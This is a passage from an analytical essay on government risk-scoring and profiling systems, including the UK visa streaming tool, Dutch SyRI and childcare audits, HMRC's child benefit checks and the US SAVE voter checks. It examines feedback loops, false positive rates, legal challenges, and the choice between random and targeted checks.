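Bolt warned that the tool risked becoming "a de facto decision-making tool". The lawyers who later challenged it cited the report as saying this had already happened, which overstates his warning. He was particularly concerned that officers would approve green applications with too little scrutiny, while the challengers were worried about red ones. He returned to the subject in 2020. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, from an immigration law news site, reports that his inspectors were confident officers did not automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officers assessed green ones individually, since Croydon granted 99.5% of them.

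The best evidence that ratings influenced decisions is the 2017 report's remark that managers appeared to use the rating to justify particular decisions that inspectors disputed. But the same managers had described the rating as simply an indicator of risk.

### Nationality and the feedback loop

During the lawsuit, the Home Office admitted that nationality was one of the factors the tool used. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and the tool automatically gave a red rating to anyone whose nationality was on it. Other nationalities could also contribute to an amber or red rating. The Equality Act prohibits discrimination by nationality but lets a minister authorise closer examination of people of particular nationalities, and the Home Office had such an authorisation. The challengers argued that the authorisation covered only extra scrutiny, and that the ratings were also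 influencing decisions.

A nationality could get onto the list if the Home Office associated it with many "adverse events", such as overstaying or working without permission. Visa refusals also counted, which the challengers said created a feedback loop.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 visa applicants a year, of whom 100 do not meet the rules, and 20 visitors a year who overstay. The Home Office lists a nationality if it has more than 90 adverse events per 1,000 applications, and A is already on the list because of a scandal years ago.

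1. The tool rates everyone from A red and most people from B green. Officers examine A's applicants suspiciously and refuse 250 of them, including many who meet the rules. They look at B's applicants quickly and refuse 40.
2. The Home Office adds the refusals to the overstays. A has 270 adverse events and B has 60.
3. A remains on the list and B stays off it, so next year the tool again rates everyone from A red and officers refuse another 250.

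Even if A's visitors stopped overstaying, the refusals alone would keep A on the list. The loop can also occur when every refusal is correct. If officers refused exactly the 100 applicants from A who did not meet the rules, A would still have 120 adverse events, while B would have 60 because officers had missed most of its unqualified applicants. If a higher count also made officers more suspicious, refusals could rise from year to year.

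This complaint is separate from the objection to using nationality at all. Even a government entitled to screen some nationalities more closely needs to know which ones pose a greater risk, and it cannot learn that from a count that includes its own refusals. The government could have left refusals out of the count, or had officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the ratings and compared the results. The rules for the list show how a feedback loop could arise, but the refusal rates that became public are not broken down by nationality, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it was.

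### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, began its challenge in October 2019 with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that works on technology and law. Press reports had drawn attention to the tool earlier that year. The Digital Freedom Fund, a foundation, supported the initial claim with an emergency grant and then helped fund the rest of the litigation (Vink, 2021, *UK Home Office visa application streaming algorithm*). In its defence, the Home Office said it used the tool "only" to allocate applications, "not to decide them" (quoted in Hellard, *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*).

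The case revealed the role of nationality, the existence of the list and the rules for inclusion on it. Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), a statement from campaigners, complains that the Home Office never explained what other factors the tool used.

On 3 August 2020, before a judge could hear the case, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. In the meantime, it would sort applications without regard to nationality. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimants, reports in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that the Home Office also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection and to disclose the assessments. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa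 algorithm"* (2020) quotes a deadline of 30 October for the redesign.

The challenge stopped the tool, and the claimants' lawyers called it the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports that the Home Office denied the tool was discriminatory. No court ruled on the question, so the next claimant will have to argue the same points from the beginning. The reported undertakings concerned only future applications. A person whom an officer had wrongly refused in 2018 could apply again and pay another fee, which for a visitor had been £87 in 2017.

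The inspector described the tool and its risks in July 2017. The Home Office accepted three of his five recommendations in full and two in part, but kept using the tool for three more years. It stopped about ten months after a charity took it to court.

### The marriage tool and its successors

The Home Office also uses a triage tool that sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail". Couples who fail may be investigated for a sham marriage entered into for immigration purposes, and may have to wait longer for permission to marry. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in 2023 that couples could go through this without learning that an automated tool was involved. Home Office figures showed that the tool gave some nationalities a "fail" disproportionately often, including Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians.

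The charity asked for the tool's criteria under freedom of information law, and the Home Office refused. In early 2023 the Information Tribunal, which hears appeals in such disputes, upheld the refusal but accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination". Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that does not mention nationality still puts people of some nationalities at a disadvantage. It is lawful if the government can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so the tribunal did not find the tool illegal. It suggested that the charity could challenge the tool's legality in a judicial review, a lawsuit over whether a public body has acted lawfully.

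As a result, the Public Law Project could show that results differed by nationality, but not which criterion caused the difference or whether a fairer one would work as well. It began the first stage of a judicial review that February. One of its arguments did not depend on either point. The evidence suggested that officials did not review every "fail" before it led to an investigation, and if so, it argued, the minister had in effect handed software a decision that the law assigns to her.

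In *Immigration AI in 2025*, Kapadia (2025) surveys the Home Office's newer tools, relying largely on press reports and on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. One tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends enforcement action and was processing about 41,000 people liable to removal from the country. Officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button, so agreeing is easier, as with the streaming tool. Nobody specifically tells the people concerned that the tool is involved.

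The Home Office's main casework database had merged different people's details, causing errors in more than 76,000 people's records. The department also announced trials of software that estimates asylum seekers' ages from their faces, and it has tested AI summaries in asylum casework. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* examined the department's preparations for a "digital contactless border".

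Kapadia suggests that the 2020 victory encouraged the Home Office to build less visible systems. The enforcement tool does not fit that explanation well, since it had been in wide use since 2019–20. More likely, the lawsuit removed one tool and left the department's general approach unchanged.

### SyRI: a secret system in court

In February 2020, six months before the streaming tool ended, a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a secret system for detecting welfare fraud. The government used it on residents in general rather than immigrants in particular, but the judgment shows that a court can stop a system the government refuses to explain without requiring proof that it made a mistake.

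van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, explain how it worked. Public bodies, including the tax authority and municipalities, supplied data to a central bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the records and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of the suspicious cases and sent them to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which analysed them further. The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as a sudden rise in someone's bank balance or the ownership of several garages. But it kept the actual model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret. It refused to disclose them to parliament because fraudsters might learn from them, and told the court little more.

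Six organisations sued, including a large trade union and a group of human rights lawyers. They argued that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state agreed that SyRI interfered with this right, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology to do so. But the law allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data, did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and did not specify what counted as a sign of risk. The court held that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for anyone to conclude that the interference was necessary.

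Secrecy therefore counted against the Dutch government, whereas it protected the Home Office in the marriage case, mainly because the courts had different questions to decide. The Information Tribunal only had to decide whether to release a document. The Dutch judges had to decide whether the government had justified an intrusion, which it could hardly do while refusing to describe the system. If they had required a plaintiff whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, the case might never have started, because people had no right to be told they had been flagged.

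van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the immediate effects limited. The court ruled on this particular law and left open whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under European privacy law. A more open and precise law might allow a similar system. The ruling did not extend to the tax authority's separate childcare model, which used citizenship as an indicator. Nor was the correction quick. The Data Protection Authority and the Council of State had criticised the plans by 2014, the government largely ignored them, and parliament passed the law without a debate.

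### The parents who seemed to have emigrated

In the summer of 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began stopping Child Benefit for parents who appeared to have left the country. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants normally have to live in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC, so it obtained travel records from the Home Office. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the public spending watchdog, describes what went wrong.

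The records came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure. They showed who intended to fly, so a parent who cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. They did not cover ferries or trains. Someone who flew from Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border seemed never to have returned.

HMRC knew that the data had limits. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a person was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, of whom 61% turned out to be ineligible. When it expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also went back five years rather than one, which HMRC noticed only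 after the rollout had started.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It wanted evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which probably went to the majority of the claimants. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension manually. This gave claimants little protection, since staff no longer checked the payroll records first.

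In a letter to parliament's Treasury Committee giving the latest figures, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not. About 61% of the people whose payments HMRC had stopped were therefore false positives. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. These figures replace higher ones from January, when HMRC reported restoring about 17,000 payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

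Even the newer figures are uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it probably accepted some who were ineligible. But it also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have missed the letter. The number it considered ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July 2026 as people challenged its decisions.

Claimants noticed the problem first and phoned to complain. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), journalists and members of parliament took up their complaints from mid-October, and the Treasury Committee later called HMRC's approach "cavalier". HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, ran a simplified payroll check on the existing ones, and had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. The National Audit Office found that HMRC made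 its changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging.

That was far quicker than in any of the Australian or Dutch cases, though HMRC could have limited the damage further. The proportion of claimants calling had already risen by early October, and HMRC realised around mid-month that it had to act. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new cases, more than in any other week.

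Only HMRC could stop the suspensions at once. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC then used the data, and HMRC had not told the board that it had dropped the initial payroll check. The Treasury Committee could question HMRC's chief executive but not give him orders. He still had reason to respond, because the error was embarrassing and easy to prove from HMRC's own records.

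HMRC apologised and backdated the payments of eligible parents. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It defended the scheme by citing the low level of compensation, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive any, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people suffered either.

The scheme restarted in March 2026. HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives people a month to respond before it suspends payments. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed, the claimant was ineligible. The data still flag many people who have done nothing wrong, but they can respond while their payments continue.

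### Citizens flagged as possible noncitizens

The US Department of Homeland Security runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that for decades checked the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and allowed states to upload whole lists of registered voters. The system flags people who may not be citizens and so may not be entitled to vote.

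NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, according to the government, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states by September 2026 and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,300. The government had not published an error rate for these flags. According to NPR, SAVE cannot confirm the citizenship of certain categories of people born abroad who later became citizens.

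Independent checks suggest that many flags are wrong. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are citizens* (2026) cites an examination that found 22% of those flagged were US citizens. If that rate held for everyone SAVE had flagged by September, about 6,300 of them would be citizens. Truthdig's *Judge: SAVE Act ‘Trampled’ Voter Privacy* reports a finding, which the government did not dispute in court, that 25% of those flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. That figure excludes any citizens who had not yet shown proof.

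Officials have cited a much more favourable figure. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department told Congress SAVE was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and that it had cut its target to 97%. This figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not the chance that a flagged voter is a noncitizen. When very few voters are noncitizens, a system can be right about almost everyone and still be wrong about a large share of the few it flags. Six thousand mistaken flags among 65 million voters is an error rate of about 0.01%, but more than a fifth of all the flags.

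A flag alone does not remove a voter from the roll. Texas sent lists of flagged voters to the counties and told them to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who did not respond within 30 days. At least three citizens temporarily lost their registrations. A state spokesperson told the Texas Tribune that the counties had established citizenship for "a handful" of voters, and that this meant the process was working exactly as it should. That claim is reasonable where the check catches errors before they do harm, but less convincing where the state could have found the proof itself, and it leaves out voters who miss a letter.

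County election officials were among the first to notice the errors, because they had the lists and often the documents. In Duval County in South Texas, SAVE flagged three voters, all of them citizens. The Texas Tribune found that the system had wrongly flagged at least 87 voters in 29 counties. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported the problem nationally by the end of 2025, about seven months after states began using the new version. In the same article, a senior Justice Department official said the checks had found several thousand noncitizens on the rolls, but the department would not say whether these cases were confirmed or only flagged.

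Some counties were reluctant to cancel registrations based on a list, which gave them a modest power to limit the harm locally. Stopping the system nationally took a lawsuit, which a privacy group and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, filed in September 2025. In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled that the system could not continue in its current form (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). The order in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) set aside the department's official notice of the changes to the database.

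The ruling rested mainly on privacy law, because the agencies had combined and shared data in ways that Congress had not allowed. The judge also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Texas Tribune, that the agencies had used citizenship data "they knew to be unreliable". As in the SyRI case, privacy law let organisations challenge the whole system rather than contest wrong flags one at a time.

On 25 September 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the government to use SAVE again while the case continues, so voters went into the November elections without the protection they had won in June. The majority reasoned that the lower court's order prevented individual checks that federal law permits even shortly before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. The Court has not yet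 decided whether the system is lawful.

### Do people without a vote have weaker protection?

Governments seem likely to correct errors against foreigners more slowly than errors against citizens, because foreign applicants cannot vote, many cannot appeal, and few can get the documents they would need to prove a mistake. The two British cases fit this well. The visa tool ran for five years, while HMRC changed course within weeks of its scheme going wrong, partly because parents could complain to their members of parliament.

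The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (2014) examined visitor visa refusals in Paris that carried only limited rights of appeal. Bolt found that the Croydon office had kept none of the supporting papers in 47 of the applications his team sampled, even where its guidance required them. In such cases, neither the applicant nor a reviewer could later check what the officer had seen.

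But applicants abroad had some help. A dedicated inspector reported on the streaming tool two years after its introduction, while the public had no comparable account of Robodebt's illegality at that stage. British equality law also applied to the applicants, and a charity could use it on their behalf. According to EIN, there was a precedent from 2004, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that immigration officers at Prague Airport had discriminated against Roma who wanted to travel to the UK.

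Membership also did not guarantee quick correction. Most Robodebt victims and Dutch parents could vote, but they waited for years. American citizens flagged by SAVE had votes, lawyers and a judgment in their favour, yet the system is running again. Being able to vote can even expose people to scrutiny, since these citizens were checked because they were on the voter rolls.

Part of the difference between the two British cases comes from how easily people can notice and disprove an error, rather than from membership. A parent sees at once that her payment has stopped, and a payslip may be enough to prove that she lives in the country. A visa applicant does not know her rating, and often no document could prove a refusal wrong, because officers have to judge whether a visitor will go home. Couples in the marriage tool's "fail" group are in a similar position, even though they are already in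 Britain and one of them may be a British citizen. None of these cases can separate the two explanations, because in none of them did the same software make equally visible errors about citizens and foreigners.

The argument is strongest on remedies. HMRC owed the parents money and paid it back, and an American county can restore a voter's registration. A refused visitor has no comparable entitlement, and nobody can undo her missing a wedding or conference. Her best remedy was usually to apply again, but under the rules for the "suspect" list, a second refusal could have counted as another adverse event against her nationality.

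## Statistical audits of systems in use

A parent who appealed against a Dutch repayment demand could argue about her receipts, but not about why the tax authority had selected her for a check. The decision letter did not give the reason, and the judge looked mainly at the written grounds for the decision. According to *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), even parents who saw their files could often tell only that they had been checked, not why.

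A statistical audit compares how a system treats whole groups, so it can reveal a pattern that no single file contains, but it cannot show whether a particular parent would still have been checked if she had been of Dutch origin.

### Three rates and a random sample

Auditors use three main measures. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. The hit rate is the share of flagged cases in which officials later confirm an error. The false positive rate is the share of people with no error in their case whom the system flags.

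In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 2,000 of them belong to group A.

| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 7.5% |
| Errors confirmed | 40 | 90 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 15% |
| Flagged, but no error | 360 | 510 |

The agency can calculate all of this from its own records. It cannot calculate the false positive rate, because that requires knowing how many applicants in each group made no error, and the agency has never checked most applicants. Any number of the 1,600 people in group A whom the system did not flag could have made errors.

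To estimate how many applicants have errors, the agency checks a random sample from each group, regardless of whom the system flagged. Suppose it finds errors in 3% of each sample. Group A then has about 60 applicants with errors and 1,940 without. The system flagged 360 of those 1,940, a false positive rate of 18.6%. Among everyone else, about 240 have errors and 7,760 do not, and the system flagged 510 of those 7,760, or 6.6%. An applicant without errors is therefore nearly three times as likely to be flagged in group A as outside it.

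When errors are this rare, the sample changes the false positive rate only slightly. If the unflagged people in group A had made no errors, the rate would still be 18.4%. The sample is more useful for testing whether group A needs closer attention, as the agency might argue in its defence. It shows that the two groups make errors equally often. The agency confirmed errors in 2% of all applications from group A and only 1.1% of the rest because the system caught 40 of the 60 errors in group A and only 90 of the 240 elsewhere.

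If the agency checks 500 people in a group and finds 15 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anything from just under 2% to almost 5%. An audit with samples this small could easily miss a real difference between a group with an error rate of 2% and one with a rate of 4%.

### Childcare applications in 2014 and 2018

Dozens of Dutch parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the tax authority had discriminated against them. Because it could not establish this from their files, the Institute asked the authority for data on everyone who had received childcare allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). The Institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had no Dutch nationality, had a second nationality or had migrated recently, and compared them with everyone else.

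The results for 2014, published in September 2022, show the share of each group that the authority subjected to each measure:

| Measure | Foreign origin | Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the final award | 16.56% | 10.37% |
| Rule selecting high allowances | 2.63% | 0.48% |
| Risk classification model | 2.69% | 0.33% |
| Fraud team (CAF) investigation | 1.05% | 0.07% |
| Any of these checks | 21.38% | 11.03% |
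| Label of malice or gross negligence | 3.25% | 0.48% |

The Institute mostly expressed the gaps as odds ratios. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. It is close to the ratio of the percentages selected when selection is rare, but larger when selection is common. For the risk model, the odds ratio was 8.39 and the ratio of the percentages was about 8.2. For all checks together, the odds ratio was 2.19, although 21.38% is only 1.94 times 11.03%.

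The risk model selected parents of foreign origin at a much higher rate than other parents, but it selected few people overall. The ordinary check before the final award affected the two groups less unequally, yet it contributed more to the overall gap because it affected so many more parents. Switching off the model would therefore have left most of the gap in place. By 2018 the gaps had narrowed, but the model still selected 0.91% of parents of foreign origin and 0.16% of other parents.

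The gaps remained when the Institute compared only parents who used the same type of childcare, were of the same sex or had the same number of children. It did not compare parents with similar incomes. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so income may explain part of the gaps, especially for the rule that selected high allowances. Even if it does, the authority would still have to justify the indirect discrimination.

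The data did not include the outcomes of the checks, so the Institute could calculate selection rates but not hit rates or false positive rates, and it could not tell whether parents of foreign origin had made more mistakes. It did not need to know this, because Dutch law requires a complainant only to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the agency must then prove that it did not discriminate. The Institute decided that its figures were enough to shift the burden of proof in every individual complaint, so the authority would have to justify how it had selected each parent who complained.

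The audit came too late to change the risk model, which the authority had stopped using by 2019. The authority held the data, so the finance ministry could have run a similar comparison years earlier. In April 2022, the ministry sent parliament an analysis of whom the model had selected for manual review, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter from the junior finance minister to the House of Representatives.

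### Students who lived near their parents

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and sends inspectors to visit some of them at home. To choose whom to visit, it gave each student a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. The score did not use nationality or ethnic origin.

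In 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. The investigative platform Investico had gathered a large sample of court cases over alleged grant fraud, and 97% involved such students, according to questions to the education minister published by the Tweede Kamer (2023). Court cases are a poor guide to who was selected for checks, because they depend on who decides to sue, but such a high figure needed explaining.

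DUO could not readily check the claim, because it had no data on students' origins. The education ministry hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had to rely instead on the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, according to a minister's answer in the Tweede Kamer (2024). DUO then asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to link its records to data on the birthplaces of more than 300,000 recipients and their parents. The office released figures only for groups of more than ten people, so the auditors never learned an individual student's origin. This arrangement deals with a common objection to such audits, that an agency must collect sensitive data on everyone to find out whether it discriminates.

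The non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit analysed the figures in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which concentrates on 2014. That year, 248,650 students received the grant, and 22% of them had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. The score rated students with this background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

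The disparity came from the education and distance criteria. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational training, which the score treated as risky, but only 13.2% of those at research universities. They also made up more than 40% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, which the score also treated as risky, but 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The age criterion worked in their favour, because they tended to be older and the score treated younger students as riskier, but it did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

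DUO staff then went through each region's list and decided whom to visit, which widened the gap. Even among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Overall, DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin.

Human review, which is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, made the disparity much worse here. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, although it did not investigate what caused the gap. It noted that work instructions could have contributed, for instance by ruling out visits to student houses.

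Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. This is close to a comparison of false positive rates, but the denominator is all recipients of the grant rather than only those entitled to it.

The share of visits that found misuse is harder to reconcile with the auditors' conclusions. DUO found misuse in 1,240 of its 2,810 visits, and 86.3% of those cases involved students with a non-European background. These students also accounted for 45.5% of the 1,570 visits that found nothing. These figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of its visits to everyone else. For 2019, the same calculation gives roughly a half and a third. Algorithm Audit attributed the high number of misuse findings in this group largely to excessive checking. More visits would explain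 a larger number of findings, but not a larger share of visits that found misuse.

Misuse may have been more common in this group, staff may have had stronger grounds for selecting these students, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The minister thought the bias seemed to extend to the visits themselves, but Algorithm Audit could not test this. DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups, but this is weak reassurance because DUO was reviewing its own decisions. A random sample could have shown whether misuse was more common, as in the invented example. DUO had drawn such samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small.

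DUO and the minister apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before the data on origin were available. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the minister thought the new figures suggested a stronger bias than earlier work based on surnames and estimates had. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) reports that the government set aside €61 million in 2024 to repay students.

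### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud or error. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

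Outsiders could not examine the model until the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained it through freedom of information requests. Many other authorities had refused to release theirs. With a working copy, the reporters could invent a welfare recipient, change one fact about her and see how her score changed. In 2023 they reported that the score tended to rise for women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. They also obtained data on the 12,707 past investigations used to train the model, and found that its predictions were not much better than chance.

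This method isolates the effect of a single characteristic, which comparing selection rates can't do. To find out how many people the city wrongly investigated as a result, the reporters would have needed the outcomes for the people the model had selected and for a random sample of the others.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. It used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality, sex and age. When the developers tested an early version on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, and men more often than women. They reduced these differences by giving some of the past cases more weight in training.

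In 2023 the city tried the revised model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusually good access to the model and its test results.

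A welfare recipients' council had opposed the model from the start. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as potential suspects, not only to bias in who was suspected, so a better test result would not have resolved their objection. The pilot shows that a model can look fair on past cases and be biased on new ones. It does not prove that a fair model is impossible, since a city with more data or a more stable caseload might do better. For an agency, the most useful part of Amsterdam's approach is that it tested the model on real applications before adopting it and had a politician in charge who was willing to accept the result. The three-month test did far less harm than Rotterdam's model, which was in use for four years.

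### A department that audits itself

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and advances are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The department holds all the data and carried out its own fairness analysis in February 2024. The public learned of the analysis that December, when the Public Law Project, the charity that challenged the marriage tool, obtained a copy under freedom of information law and *The Guardian* reported its contents.

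The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that the differences were unlikely to arise by chance, though not necessarily large in practice. The department blacked out the details showing which groups fared worse, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the information. It had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion, partly because many claimants do not answer optional questions about themselves. DUO had the same gap in its data and filled it with help from the statistics office.

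The department concluded that it had no immediate concern about discrimination and kept using the model, partly because an official makes the final decision. The DUO figures are a reason for caution about that argument. An official can refuse to act on a flag, but the claimant still faces a delay, and reviewing flagged cases cannot find errors by people the model did not flag. The department deserves some credit for doing an analysis that many agencies never do. But because it chose what to test and what to publish, nobody outside the department could judge whether its conclusion was reasonable.

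### Random checks or targeted ones?

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission set up after the childcare scandal, wants the government to stop trying to predict who is likely to cheat. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) ("Principles for profiling") calls on the government to end current uses of data-driven profiling, which sorts people by shared characteristics or behaviour, and to check people at random or check everyone. The commission repeated the call in its final report that June, according to *State Commission*, published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

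The State Commission argues that profiling often leads to discrimination, and that removing bias from the software does not solve the problem. Models are trained on the results of earlier selective checks, much as Britain's "suspect" nationality list was based partly on past visa refusals. Several agencies may also flag the same people, each for reasons that look proportionate in isolation. And people who fit no profile may cheat more if they realise they are unlikely to be checked.

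Agencies target their checks because they don't have the staff to check everyone and want to find as many errors as possible. In the invented example, the system's 1,000 flags led to 130 confirmed errors, while 1,000 random checks would find about 30. The Department for Work and Pensions has said its model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

The commission's report says that there is often no evidence that profiling works, particularly that it works better than random sampling. One of the commission's members, the computer scientist Sennay Ghebreab, went further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that research shows random sampling to be "just as effective, if not more effective". The report's point does not establish this, because profiling could work better even if nobody has shown that it does.

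The research the report cites on this point includes a 2010 article on ethnic profiling by the computational scientist William Press. To illustrate his argument, suppose that exactly one of ten passengers is a smuggler. Guards think there is a 50% chance that it is passenger 1, and they divide the remaining 50% equally among the other nine. They search one passenger at a time and do not remember whom they have already searched.

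1. If they choose at random, they have a one in ten chance of picking the smuggler each time, so they need ten searches on average.
2. If they choose in proportion to their suspicions, they search passenger 1 half the time. They need two searches on average if she is the smuggler and 18 if someone else is. Since each case is equally likely, the average is again ten.
3. The best they can do is to choose in proportion to the square root of the probabilities, which reduces the average to eight.

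Targeting in proportion to risk therefore gains nothing, because the guards waste so many searches on the same suspect. This result depends on the guards not remembering whom they have searched. If they kept a list, they would search passenger 1 first and need 3.5 searches on average, compared with 5.5 in random order. A benefits office keeps records, so it need not check the same application twice. Press's result may apply to airports, or to agencies that keep rechecking the same families, but it does not show that random checks find as many errors among new applications.

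The commission argues more convincingly that agencies define success too narrowly. Agencies should aim for more than finding more errors per check, and discrimination can be expensive to put right. According to DutchNews, the government has spent more than €9 billion on compensation for the childcare scandal. Profiling cannot account for all of that spending, because the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined parents however the authority had selected them.

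Random checks would not reduce the overall burden, either. In the invented example, they would put about 970 blameless people through a check, compared with 870 under the biased system, but they would spread the burden evenly, so that group A faced 200 checks rather than 400. How much this matters depends on what a check involves. If it stops a family's income, the agency could probably do more good by continuing payments during the check, as HMRC now does at first, than by changing how it selects people. Checking everyone avoids unequal selection, but it is practical only when each check takes few resources, and DUO could not have visited nearly 250,000 students.

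The basis for an agency's targeting also matters. In the first cases HMRC closed after it restarted its Child Benefit checks, almost half of the claimants were ineligible, a rate that random checks would be unlikely to approach. HMRC compared records of what each claimant had apparently done, whereas DUO's score relied on characteristics that a student shared with thousands of others. A claimant can correct a wrong travel record by showing that she came home, but a student has no way to show that her type of education is not grounds for suspicion.

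An agency could set aside some checks for a random sample and keep most of the benefit of targeting. If it replaced 100 of the 1,000 targeted checks in the example with random ones, it would expect to find about ten fewer errors out of 130. One year's sample would be too small to compare groups, but after several years the agency could measure error rates and test whether its targeting was fair. The British department's comparison with random selection shows that a large agency can do at least part of this.

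If the government insists on profiling, the State Commission wants it to show first that each use is necessary and does not discriminate. A central regulator would test systems in advance and look for people whom several agencies target at once. Agencies' own assessments are a poor substitute. In 2025 research cited by the commission, the foundation Algorithm Audit found that agencies had classed only 13 of 370 government algorithms as high-risk, and it criticised this result.

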